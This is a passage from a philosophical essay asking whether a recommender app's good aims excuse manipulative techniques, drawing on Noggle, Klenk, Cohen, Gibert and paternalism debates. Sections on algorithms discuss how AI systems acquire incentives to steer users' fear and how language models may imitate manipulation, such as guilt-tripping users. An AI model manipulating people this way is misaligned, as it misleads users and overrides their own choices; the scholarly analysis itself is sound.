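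Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, objects that manipulation needn't deceive anyone. In her example, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, but her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill considers this manipulation even if Janice knows what he is doing. In a second version, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it, and she feels so guilty that she does. Barnhill doesn't consider this manipulation. Mike may mean well both times, so his good intentions can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that guilt is a fitting response to embezzlement but not to a holiday.

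Barnhill's definition of manipulation requires that the influence typically or probably isn't in the person's interest, so a well-meant influence that happens to help someone can still be manipulative. Barnhill describes a patient who refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. Barnhill thinks the nurse manipulates him, even though the medicine greatly reduces his risk of another heart attack. Her definition can allow for this because patients who choose treatments to please a flirtatious nurse will typically do worse. By the same reasoning, an app that frightens people with imaginary losses would manipulate a shopper even on a night when the fear saved her money.

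Cohen (2025) gives outcomes a more direct role. He thinks that no strict definition of manipulation is possible and that influences resemble the clear cases to different degrees. What connects them is the idea of operating a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that he thinks make the comparison apt:

- the influencer intends to influence the person in this mechanical way
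- the influence works by getting into her head
- it exploits her psychological vulnerabilities
- it isn't transparent
- it has effects on her that she doesn't want
- it differs from what people would expect in the situation

If the two apps use the same techniques, they may share the first four features. They can differ on unwanted effects, because the shopper might be glad to want fewer clothes but regret spending an evening on videos. But the engagement system could be less manipulative with respect to expectations, since people expect entertainment apps to compete for their attention but may not expect a meditation app to frighten them. On Cohen's account, the non-attachment system could be less manipulative overall but still manipulate people.

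Developers would have to find out which effects users don't want. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that platforms could ask users how much time they want to spend on the platform next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The first answer is better evidence, because an app that changes what people want may also change what they approve of.

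### A good result through an unfounded fear

Other definitions depend on whether the influence leads someone into error. Suppose a designer of the non-attachment system sincerely believes that craving is a mistake. He knows that the shopper spends about $60 a month on clothes and has $9,000 in savings, enough to cover that spending for more than twelve years. He still approves this alert for her: "Some people lose everything to a habit like this."

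The sentence is true but misleading. It frightens the shopper into putting her phone down, and after a few weeks she wants fewer clothes. The designer thinks she now wants what she ought to want, but he knows the fear that changed her was unfounded.

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. Noggle used the influencer's own version of these ideals as the standard, and Werner (2024) explains why in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or annoyance, so there may be no objective standard for emotions. If the standard were the target's ideals, people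 would often be unable to tell whether they were manipulating her. Noggle's choice also makes manipulation resemble lying, because a liar says what he himself believes to be false.

On this definition, a sincere aim can keep an influence from being manipulation. Suppose the designer shows the shopper the photograph of mouldy coats because he thinks disgust is a fitting response to waste. He is then trying to bring her feelings closer to his ideal. Barnhill reports that Noggle calls such influence "non-rational counseling" and distinguishes it from manipulation.

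The alert about losing everything doesn't qualify, because the designer wants the shopper to feel a fear that is unjustified by his own standards. He manipulates her even if he is right about what she ought to want in the end. Werner argues that Noggle's account needs ideals for how people arrive at their attitudes as well as for the attitudes themselves. If only the shopper's final desire mattered, a designer could use any lie that eventually led to a fitting desire without manipulating anyone.

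Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a case that is harder to judge. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and there are good reasons to do so, but Bart trusts only sources that support Donald Trump. Bart also loves donkeys and firmly believes that anyone associated with them should hold office. Kelly appeals to this belief and wins his vote. Klenk thinks this would be manipulation under Noggle's 1996 definition, but he isn't sure that it is. The designer's case seems clearer because the designer creates a fear that the shopper has no reason to feel, whereas Kelly draws on something Bart already believes.

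Relying on the influencer's own standards also lets people with bad standards avoid the charge of manipulation. If the designer sincerely believed that every shopper should be terrified of losing everything, the same alert would no longer count as manipulation. Noggle accepted a similar consequence for a racist who sincerely thinks that racial fear is appropriate. Werner imagines a man, Egon, who believes that other people's ideal state is whatever serves his own interests. By Noggle's definition, Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions without manipulating them. An executive who honestly believed that everyone's best evenings were spent on his platform could defend the engagement system in the same way.

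It may also be unclear what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person. For example, the designer might love living with few possessions, while the shopper might be a fashion student. He ignores her needs and values if he asks only what he would want in her place, but if he adopts all her values, he is no longer using his own standards. Werner concludes that the definition doesn't tell a well-meaning influencer how to resolve this.

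### Errors by an objective standard

Jason Hanna avoids the problem of sincere but mistaken influencers by using an objective standard. What matters on his view is whether the state that the influence produces is in fact faulty. Applied to the fear that the alert arouses, the two standards give different answers when the designer is wrong about whether the fear is justified:

| The designer thinks the fear is... | In fact it is... | By his own standard | By an objective standard |
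|---|---|---|---|
| unfounded | unfounded | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| justified | unfounded | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| unfounded | justified | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| justified | justified | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

The first row is the original case. In the second, the designer has misread the shopper's bank balance. In the third, she has large debts that he doesn't know about, so she has good reason to be afraid even though he only meant to scare her.

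Werner finds that an objective standard also has counter-intuitive results. If the designer and the shopper both thought carefully about her love of clothes and wrongly concluded that she would be better off without it, the app could count as manipulating her even though it moved her towards a state they both considered ideal. Werner reports that Noggle later proposed using the influencer's standards to judge whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective standards to decide public policy. A regulator could then object to the alert without establishing what the designer believed, but Werner points out that people would be using the word "manipulation" in two different senses.

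In his 2025 theory, the Mistake Account, Noggle now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, such as an unfounded fear, or a choice that goes against the person's better judgement. On this account, the alert is manipulation because it works through the shopper's unfounded fear, whatever desire she ends up with.

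One mistake doesn't excuse another. Suppose a man's watch is ten minutes slow. His wife tells him that his nine o'clock train leaves at 8:50, and he reaches the platform when his watch shows 8:50, just in time. The second error cancels the effect of the first, but he now has two false beliefs. His wife could have told him instead that his watch was slow.

Critics dispute parts of the Mistake Account, including its claim that people who give in to manipulative pressure always act against their better judgement. Whether the alert is manipulation doesn't depend on that claim, because the alert works by producing an unfounded fear. Under the Mistake Account, the alert is manipulation despite the designer's good aim. It is also manipulation under the 1996 definition, unless the designer persuades himself that the fear is justified.

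### Whether correcting a distortion is a different technique

A defender of the non-attachment system might reply that the second premise is wrong. Both apps send alerts and show photographs, but one corrects distorted desires and the other creates them. Similarly, the sentence "Your watch is slow" can help or mislead a man, depending on whether it is true. Mike's weekend of making Janice feel guilty was manipulation when she had booked a holiday but not when she had stolen money. If a technique is defined partly by whether it makes someone's beliefs and feelings more or less accurate, two identical alerts can be different techniques.

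This reply works only if craving is a mistake and not just a source of pain. A dentist who stops a toothache isn't correcting the patient, and if craving only makes people suffer, an app that reduces it helps them without correcting anything. Craving would involve a mistake if it rested on a false expectation. The shopper might expect a new coat to please her for months, although the last three pleased her for a day. Her craving would also be a mistake by her own standards if she wanted the coat far more than she thought she had reason to.

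Developers could test the first possibility by asking the shopper before each purchase how pleased she expects to be in a week, then asking a week later how pleased she is. The questionnaire in the example can't test this because it records only how strong her urges are. The broader claim that a good life contains less wanting would be harder to test, and people reject it for reasons unrelated to false predictions.

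The particular desire the app weakens must also be mistaken. A woman whose only winter coat has fallen apart has a good reason to want another. If the app reduces her desire for that coat as much as her desire for a fourth black jacket, it corrects her desire for the jacket but distorts her desire for the coat.

Finally, the method has to remove the mistake instead of working around it. An explanation of how urges rise and fade can show the shopper that her urge will pass even if she buys nothing. The alert leaves her expectations about clothes unchanged and adds a fear, just as the wife added a false train time. So the reply doesn't work for the alert, even if craving is always a mistake.

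A good aim isn't needed to keep the explanation from being manipulation either, because it is already rational persuasion. Such an aim could make a difference with emotional influences that fit the facts, such as the photograph of the coats in the non-attachment app, which might fit them.

### Recklessness, unconscious motives and carelessness

The designer in the example knew that the fear was unfounded. Suppose a colleague approves the same alert without looking at anyone's finances. He isn't trying to cause an unfounded fear, because he hasn't considered whether it would be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get someone to do what you want, while being reckless about how you do it, can be enough for manipulation. The colleague could fit that description even though he wants the shopper to suffer less.

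Baron also thinks that manipulators may be unaware of their aim. The philosopher Kate Manne supports a similar view with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne tells the story so that this seems to be the purpose of the gifts, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Philosophers who require a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But if Manne is right, the designers' honest belief that they only want to help is weak evidence that they aren't manipulating people.

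Klenk defines manipulation entirely by the influencer's attitude to methods. He argues that manipulators choose a method because it works and are careless about whether it reveals reasons to the other person, whereas persuaders choose it because it does reveal them. A method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises that reason. Arguments can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion that helps her see what matters.

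Klenk's example is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants to help them and does not want to cause irrational beliefs or feelings. Klenk uses the case against definitions of manipulation that require an intention to lead people into error. He argues that if the manager would have arranged the food the same way whether or not it revealed a reason to eat well, the manager manipulates the pupils despite his good aim.

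Klenk also rejects the idea that manipulation is carelessness about outcomes. A marketer who puts up a poster describing a new medicine's real benefits needn't care about the goals of everyone who passes it, but he doesn't manipulate them. Someone who cares about the outcome but not the process, however, seems manipulative. On this view, good aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding manipulation.

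Klenk's account has the drawback of making manipulation a very broad category. He accepts that lovers often manipulate each other and that parents manipulate young children, and he thinks much of this is innocent. He also treats manipulation as all or nothing, so the non-attachment system can't be slightly less manipulative than the engagement system. Any difference between them would have to be in how wrong they are. Cohen's account allows degrees of manipulation, so it fits the idea that a welcome outcome makes the non-attachment system less manipulative, but Klenk's better explains why the cafeteria manager's kindness doesn't settle whether the influence is manipulative.

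### What an algorithm aims at

It is less obvious what would count as carelessness in software than in its designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views. On one, manipulation requires no state of mind. On another, it requires an intention that software lacks, so software never manipulates. Jessica Pepp and colleagues think technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls such influence "manipulation-like". On Klenk's approach, software manipulates to the extent that it operates without any concern for how it influences people.

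Carroll and colleagues separate a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's choices, through the things that they affect, to its reward. The system has an incentive to control anything that lies on such a path. For the two apps, the relevant paths might be:

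- alert → fear → minutes of use → reward
- alert → fear → reported craving → reward

Both apps then have an incentive to control the user's fear, because the better goal changes a later step in the path and fear is still an earlier step.

An incentive to manipulate people doesn't guarantee that a system will manipulate them, because training may be too short or the data too limited. A system can also manipulate people without that incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models may imitate the manipulation in the novels and internet text they learn from. A non-attachment chatbot could therefore guilt-trip users even if its reward never favoured doing so.

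Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. They make clear that this implies nothing about whether software has a mind. They cite a definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The non-attachment system could meet all four conditions for a fall in reported craving, which it observes every week. But it has no measure of fear, so by this definition it doesn't intend the fear that makes the alert work. The designer who approved the alert does intend it. If developers connected the app to a heart-rate sensor, the system might come to intend the fear too.

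Another approach is to test whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. Carroll and colleagues describe work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that treats something as an agent if it would adapt in this way. Developers could simulate users who respond better to explanations than to alerts. If the non-attachment system switched to explanations, this would suggest that its behaviour is directed at lowering craving. An aim in this sense is the result that a system adjusts its choices to produce. The developers' compassion affects that aim only if they build compassion into the training.

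### Why a reward for outcomes alone is careless

The non-attachment system picks whichever message lowers reported craving most, whether or not the message reveals a reason. It would still choose by results alone if developers had it increase happiness, health or years of life instead.

However, an explanation may work only because the shopper understands it. If it had given her no reason, it would have failed and the system would have sent something else. This seems to satisfy Klenk's first condition for avoiding manipulation, that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons.

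Klenk anticipates part of this problem. He says manipulators often care about giving good reasons because good reasons can be effective, but not as an end in itself. A better test would therefore keep the effect the same and remove the good reason. Suppose one message accurately explains how urges fade, and another gives a made-up scientific explanation that calms just as many people. A system rewarded only for lowering craving would be equally likely to send either, so it would be careless in Klenk's sense even when it sent the accurate one.

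The exception is a system that is rewarded when people respond to their reasons. Developers might try to measure this by asking users why they decided against a purchase. But a user can repeat an explanation that didn't influence her, and the system would then learn to get users to give good answers to the question.

Some people will doubt that an accurate, helpful explanation can be manipulation because of how an algorithm chose it. A friend might have given the shopper the same explanation, and it would have given her the same reason to wait until morning. On accounts based only on a message's effect on her, the explanation isn't manipulative. Klenk's view is more persuasive about the system as a whole. Someone who relies on the app for a year relies on how it chooses messages, and she has no assurance that tomorrow's will be honest.

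Developers can also change that choice. They could let the system choose only from messages they have checked for accuracy and relevance, and reward it for picking the most effective one. The system then couldn't send a message that revealed no reason, however well it worked. The system itself would still have no interest in reasons, but its developers would have shown the care that Klenk asks of people, provided their checks actually controlled what it could send.

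For systems that write their own messages, Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to remove or hide the incentive to change certain parts of a person's state, such as moods or beliefs. Developers of the non-attachment system could try to stop it from gaining anything by changing users' fear, while still rewarding it for reducing their craving. They would first have to separate the fear from the craving. If the shopper buys coats because she is afraid of looking poor at work, an app can hardly reduce her craving without affecting her fear.

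## Whether a good aim makes manipulation less wrong

The argument about the two apps implies that if the alert "Some people lose everything to a habit like this" is manipulation, its designer's good aim can outweigh the wrong but can't remove it. Whether that is right depends on what makes manipulation wrong, because a good aim can remove the wrong only by removing its source.

### Harm

Manipulation often harms the person being manipulated. One partner may use guilt to control the other, or a salesman may talk a customer into a contract that exploits her. If harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, manipulation that achieved a good aim would not be wrong. The non-attachment system would not wrong a shopper who ended up better off, and its developers would have no moral reason to prefer an honest message that worked equally well.

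According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it does harm. People who agree that a nudge helps still argue about whether it is wrongfully manipulative, which would make little sense if only harm mattered. It is more plausible that manipulation is worse when it causes harm.

The harm explanation can include smaller harms, but it still covers only manipulation that hurts. The alert frightens the shopper for an evening, and that counts against it even if she ends the month $60 better off, though the saving may outweigh the fright. But if the app flattered her instead and she enjoyed it, there would be no harm to count, however calculated the flattery was.

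Harm also depends on results rather than intentions. A well-meant alert that keeps an anxious woman awake until four in the morning harms her as much as a cynical one would. On this explanation, a good aim matters only if it makes such results rarer.

### Autonomy

A more common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own decisions. Many medical ethicists hold that a patient's consent to an operation isn't valid if her doctor manipulated her into giving it, even if the doctor had good intentions.

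But manipulation can also protect a person's decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he exaggerates how ashamed her friends would be. If manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy, Irving seems to have done nothing wrong. Yet it would have been better to help Tonya honestly if he could, which suggests that there was still some reason not to manipulate her.

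Defenders of the autonomy explanation can deny that anything counted against it. They can also say that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy that evening to protect it for years. This would explain both why he was right on balance and why honest help would have been better. This second reply won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more later.

Irving's defence relies on Tonya's own decision as well as on his kindness. The developers can use the same defence when a shopper has asked for help to stop buying clothes, but not when a user only wanted sleep music.

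The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She says manipulators don't usually take away people's choices, but rely on them to choose. Irving, for example, fails unless Tonya chooses to stay away. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. A man who hides how keen he is on a first date may be manipulating the woman he is with, but few people would want courtship without any such behaviour.

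One reply is that people can keep the power to choose while losing the ability to get what they want. A woman with $9,000 in savings might want to keep enjoying the $60 of new clothes she buys each month. If the alert convinces her that she is heading for ruin, she still makes her own choice, but it no longer serves her aims. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can also say that the kind of manipulation that lovers would accept isn't wrongful. On a first date, both people know roughly what the other is doing and can do it too, whereas a shopper can't manipulate the app in return.

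These replies make it reasonable to think autonomy matters more than Buss allows. But even if she is right, her view doesn't excuse the non-attachment system. Its developers couldn't justify the alert by showing that it made users more autonomous, because on her view a loss of autonomy isn't what makes the alert wrong.

### Treating people as things

The philosopher Claudia Mills thinks manipulators see reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so for them a bad reason works as well as a good one if it influences the person. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) also compares manipulation to adjusting levers.

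The comparison fits both apps, since each algorithm picks messages by how well they work, whichever goal it is rewarded for.

Philosophers often connect this explanation with Immanuel Kant, who held that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means. But Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of what a rational person is. If respecting Tonya meant appealing only to her intellect, a friend who told her in tears how frightened he had been for her would be treating her as a thing.

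Massimo Renzo gives a version that doesn't require such cold reasoning. On his view, targets of manipulation keep their ability to respond to reasons, and the manipulator uses that ability for his own ends. The engagement system fits this description when it shows a shopper a worrying story and her efforts to make sense of it give the company ten more minutes of her time.

Renzo argues that even a benevolent manipulator imposes an end of his own on the other person, which is to make sure that she reaches her goal, whether or not she would choose to pursue it that way. This is his reply to the objection that such a manipulator serves her ends.

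That reply is convincing when the person had no say in the method, but less so when she chose it. If Tonya had asked Irving to say anything, true or not, that would keep her from going back, he would be carrying out her plan when he exaggerated. Greenspan raises the possibility that manipulation is justified only if the target would endorse the process itself. One of her examples is an employee who gets her boss to accept a proposal that he would refuse to consider if he saw it as her idea. He might be pleased with the result and still resent how she got him to agree.

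If Renzo is right, a good aim makes manipulation less wrong, but still wrong. The engagement system uses the shopper for someone else's profit and interferes with how she pursues her own goals. The non-attachment system only interferes with how she pursues her goals. Its developers' good intentions alone don't justify that interference, though her consent to the method could.

### Mistakes, character and trust

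Noggle's 2025 book gives the simpler explanation that manipulation is bad because it causes mistakes, and mistakes are bad. A good aim may make a mistake worth causing, but the mistake is still bad. It also suggests that some manipulation is only slightly bad, since a shopper who briefly overestimates the risk of debt has made a small mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this explanation captures how people feel when they find out they were manipulated. They often feel violated, which isn't how people usually feel about a mistake.

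Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a tendency to influence others too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is to offer too little guidance, as when someone lets a drunken guest drive home. People with good intentions can have either vice. A meddling uncle may want only the best for his niece, and developers may mean well when they are so wary of influence that they ignore a user's plea for help.

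Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. This could make the non-attachment system's conduct worse than the video platform's in one respect. An app marketed as caring about people invites more trust than a video platform does, so a misleading alert from it is a greater breach of trust.

### What outsiders know

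In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein's welfarist objection to manipulation is that outsiders tend to know less than the person whose life is affected. He makes the same objection to lies and paternalistic coercion. A designer who sincerely wants a shopper to be happy may still not know that she needs a black coat for a funeral on Friday.

Sunstein's objection is weaker on questions where an app's years of personal data predict better than the person does. Suppose the app has asked the shopper, a week after each late-night purchase, whether she was glad she bought the item, and she regretted eight of the last ten. She remembers the two she was glad she bought and expects to love the next coat. The app's records are a better guide than her expectations to whether she will be glad she bought it.

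A good aim doesn't remove the wrong in manipulation. An app can predict that a user will probably regret a purchase, but she may know why this one is different. The app's records may also reflect its own influence. If earlier alerts made her ashamed of buying clothes, some of the regret she reported came from the alerts and not from the clothes.

Better data can also be a reason not to manipulate her. If the app has data that she lacks, it can tell her, "You regretted eight of your last ten late-night purchases." She can then combine that figure with what she knows about Friday's funeral. The alert about losing everything leaves out this information and gives her a poor reason to stop. A developer could reply that at midnight she will ignore the figure but not the alert, though a trial would have to show this.

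*Why Libertarians Should Reject State Paternalism* argues that a prediction about someone doesn't have more authority over her than she has over her own choices, even when those choices are hard to predict, and that respect for her doesn't depend on identifying her values correctly. The essay is about governments that force people to act for their own good, and neither app uses force, but the argument also applies to a company that treats an accurate forecast of what a user will want as permission to steer her toward it. Better data can reduce the risk of harming her by mistake, but they don't show that the company is entitled to decide for her.

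### Denying that manipulation is wrong in itself

Two philosophers reject the assumption that manipulation always counts against an act. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no single feature that makes acts wrong is present in every case of manipulation. Some manipulation involves no deception, some doesn't exploit anyone, and some shows no disrespect for autonomy.

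By itself, this leaves open that every manipulative act is wrong, even if not all for the same reason. Cohen therefore also needs examples of manipulation that isn't wrong at all. He finds them in ordinary social life, where he thinks manipulation acts as a "social lubricant". A host might use a little non-rational charm to settle a nervous guest who would only feel worse if someone tried to reason with him. Cohen concludes that manipulation is too important to good human relationships to be inherently bad.

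The main objection to Cohen's view is that he uses the word "manipulation" too broadly. People who call an influence manipulation usually mean to criticise it, and most wouldn't say that the host manipulated his guest. A broad definition also leaves much of the moral question unanswered, because Cohen still has to explain why only some manipulation is wrong.

Even on Cohen's view, the non-attachment system's alert is hard to defend. It misleads the shopper and exploits her tendency to panic, and both are reasons to object to it whether or not manipulation is bad in general. His view is more helpful to a developer who wants the app to greet a discouraged user with "It's good to have you back". The greeting may be calculated, but it eases her embarrassment at having stayed away and leaves her free to close the app.

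Sophie Gibert agrees that manipulation can be wrong but denies that it is ever wrong because it is manipulation. Her abstract, which Soziopolis reprints in *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, opposes the "Reasoning View", which holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, bypasses or non-rationally influences a person's practical reasoning. Gibert defends a "Reductive View", which holds that wrongful manipulation is always wrong because it infringes some other right against interference, not a right to act autonomously. For example, a person's right to keep strangers out of her house doesn't depend on whether a burglar affects her ability to make decisions.

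On this view, the same alert could be wrong in one app and acceptable in another. If the non-attachment system chose it by reading private messages without permission, it infringed the shopper's right to privacy, and its good aim wouldn't cancel that right. But she could waive the right by agreeing to let the app read her messages.

Gibert has to show that every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes a right, and that there are independent grounds for each of those rights. When Mike spends a weekend making his daughter Janice feel guilty until she gives up her holiday, he seems to wrong her. But he doesn't break into her house, read her letters or take her money. Gibert could say that Janice has a right not to have her father use guilt to change her mind in this way, but if the only evidence for that right is that he manipulated her, it doesn't explain why the manipulation was wrong.

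### One case under different views

Suppose an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to compare views of how strongly manipulation counts against an act.

| View of manipulation | Did the interrogator act wrongly on balance? | Was there a moral reason to prefer an honest method that would have worked? |
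|---|---|---|
| Absolutely wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Pro tanto wrong | No, because saving lives outweighs the wrong | Yes |
| Prima facie wrong | No, if the danger cancels the presumption | No |
| Baron's combined view | No | Yes, unless the danger cancels the presumption |

The absolute view is the least plausible, because it would require the interrogator to let people die. The choice between the other two views matters to developers because, if the alert is pro tanto wrong, they have a reason to keep looking for an honest replacement even after a trial shows that the alert helps people. They have no such reason if the alert is only prima facie wrong and its good results cancel the presumption against it.

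Baron's combined view explains more cases than either of the simpler ones. Its exception for games is reasonable, because poker players know that bluffing is part of the game. The terrorist hasn't agreed to anything like that. A more natural explanation is that the lives at stake outweigh the wrong of manipulating her, and perhaps that her murderous plan reduces her claim to honest treatment.

Like the danger from the bomb, a good aim gives the developers a reason to influence the shopper. It doesn't mean that she has accepted their methods, as poker players accept the rules of the game. If that is right, the argument's conclusion about good aims still holds, even though manipulation doesn't always count against an act. A shared understanding with the target can cancel the presumption against manipulation, and perhaps her condition can too. Gorin's depressed patient, who couldn't respond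 properly to reasons, may be an example. The influencer's good aim doesn't cancel the presumption by itself in either case.

### When a good aim could outweigh the wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that preventing a great harm may outweigh the wrong of manipulation when there is no less wrongful way to prevent it. Developers also have to consider whether they can reverse the effects and how many people the manipulation will affect.

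Suppose a man uses the non-attachment app to control his drinking. He types that he is outside a bar and about to drive home. The app warns him that he is too drunk to drive and offers to call a taxi. When he replies that he lives only ten minutes away, the app writes, "Your daughter will never forgive you for this," although it has no information about what she would forgive.

There is a good case for sending the message. If he drives, he could kill someone else as well as himself. The honest warning has failed, and only minutes are left. If the guilt lasts, the app can explain the next morning why it wrote the message. The message still puts emotional pressure on him, but if it stops him from driving, it is hard to call it wrong on balance.

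Developers have to write a rule for many such nights, though, and their software will misread some of them. Trying the honest method first can spare most of the people who don't need pressure. Suppose the software flags 1,000 users a year as about to drive drunk, but only 100 really are. If it sends the guilt-inducing message at once, it pressures 900 people who are joking or already in bed. Suppose instead that it sends a plain warning first, which stops 60 of the 100 drivers, and 850 of the others reply that they aren't driving. The guilt-inducing message then goes to only 90 people, 40 of whom are in danger.

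How much wrong a good aim would have to outweigh depends on the method. Cholbi ranks paternalistic acts by how far they replace a person's rational agency and how much mistrust they show in it. LSE's *Identity Threat* illustrates this with Ursula, who has chosen an option called Middling, and Tina, who wants to steer her towards Cachet for her own good. Tina could delay Ursula's application, which would make Middling harder to get but leave Ursula's preference alone. Ursula would have more reason to resent plans that interfered with her other powers of choice. By the same reasoning, a ten-second delay at the checkout would wrong a shopper less than an alert that distorts her view of the risk.

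Suppose the developers send the alert about losing everything to a million ordinary shoppers. An honest explanation would save the average user $4 a week, and the alert would save her $5. The alert would therefore save users an extra $1 million a week in total, but it would also mislead a million people. If saving one shopper an extra dollar a week doesn't justify misleading her, the larger total doesn't justify misleading all of them.

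Rare harms also become almost certain when an alert reaches many users. If the alert causes a serious panic in one user in 10,000, about 100 of the million will have one, and an average saving of $5 won't reveal it. Developers would need to look separately for those users, who might be the same anxious people on whom the alert works best.

It is also much harder for the developers to claim that they have no honest alternative. The man outside the bar may drive away within minutes, but the shoppers will still be there next month, so the developers have time to test clearer explanations, spending limits that users set for themselves, or reminders in words that users have chosen. These measures may close the $1 gap without misleading anyone.

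Finally, the app can explain a message the next morning more easily than it can reverse a change in desire. A shopper who learns after a year that the alerts were misleading can turn them off, but that won't bring back her interest in clothes. Even if she doesn't want it back, that is weak evidence that the developers were right, because the alerts helped form the preference she now uses to judge the alerts.

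## Paternalism and changing desires a person has not asked to change

Suppose the developers of the non-attachment system remove every misleading alert. A woman who downloaded the app for its sleep music and finds, a year later, that she no longer cares about clothes could still object that nobody asked her whether she wanted this change. Her complaint is about paternalism, which roughly means interfering with people for their own good.

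### What makes an influence paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

- what he does interferes with her liberty or autonomy
- he does it without her consent
- he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets can meet all three conditions. So can a doctor's decision to hide a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings.

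The engagement system's developers act for profit, so whatever else they do wrong, they aren't being paternalistic. The non-attachment system's good aim therefore exposes it to an objection that doesn't apply to the engagement system. If the non-attachment system's developers also want to sell subscriptions, their motives are mixed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether "only because" is too strict for such cases.

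A person may neither consent nor refuse, for instance because she doesn't know what is happening. The woman who wanted sleep music is in that position if the app secretly re-ranks her feed.

Interference is the hardest condition to apply. Lies and threats clearly interfere, but the encyclopedia leaves open whether a wife does so when she hides her sleeping pills from a husband who might kill himself, because she may not be limiting his liberty or autonomy. Covert re-ranking is similarly unclear, because the shopper can still search for the clips the app has moved down. An accurate explanation of how urges fade doesn't seem to interfere with her.

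### Means and ends

Some paternalists would interfere only with the means people choose to reach their ends. They would make a driver wear a seat belt if he really cares more about safety than convenience. Others would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to being safer. Paternalists of the first kind may restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float, but not one who jumps because he believes it is important to be spontaneous.

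Libertarian paternalism concerns means. A nudge should serve ends that the person already has, because the test is whether people end up better off "as judged by themselves". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this stretches the word "paternalism", because a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. It suggests that "benevolence" would do just as well.

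Mira, who uses the non-attachment system, has told the app that she wants to stop buying clothes at night. If it hides shopping clips after 11 p.m., it helps her do what she already wants to do. Ruth, another user, collects old cameras. She can afford them, knows what she spends and looks forward to auctions for weeks. If the app makes her care less about cameras, it changes what she wants. By the standard of what she cares about now, that would leave her worse off, because she would lose one of the things she most enjoys.

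Ruth's general wish to be happy doesn't authorise a designer to weaken her desire to collect. A designer influenced by Buddhism might reply that if craving makes people suffer, weakening hers is a means to an end she already has. But nearly everyone wants to be happy, so by this reasoning almost any change to a person's desires would count as helping them achieve an end they already have. An executive at the engagement platform could use it to defend giving Ruth a new passion for true crime. If collecting does make her unhappy without her noticing, the designer can show her the evidence and let her decide.

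Means and ends aren't always easy to separate. Ruth may love cameras for themselves and also go to camera fairs to see her friends. If an app weakened her interest in cameras, she could lose friendships that she still wants.

The effect of a well-meant lie also depends on whether it is about means or ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie about means makes someone less likely to get what she wants but leaves her able to reflect on what she wants. A lie about a value, such as the claim that politeness mostly causes misery, undermines her thinking about how to live. Overstating the price of a coat would mislead Mira about means, while falsely telling Ruth that most collectors end up lonely would interfere with her judgement of what makes her life worth living.

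A more cautious paternalist would check whether people know what they are doing. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and bystanders can't warn him because they don't speak his language. They may stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, but if he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him. Similarly, the app could show Ruth her yearly spending and ask whether she is comfortable with it. If she says yes, this argument gives the developers no reason to keep trying to change her desire.

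### Whether people have true preferences to respect

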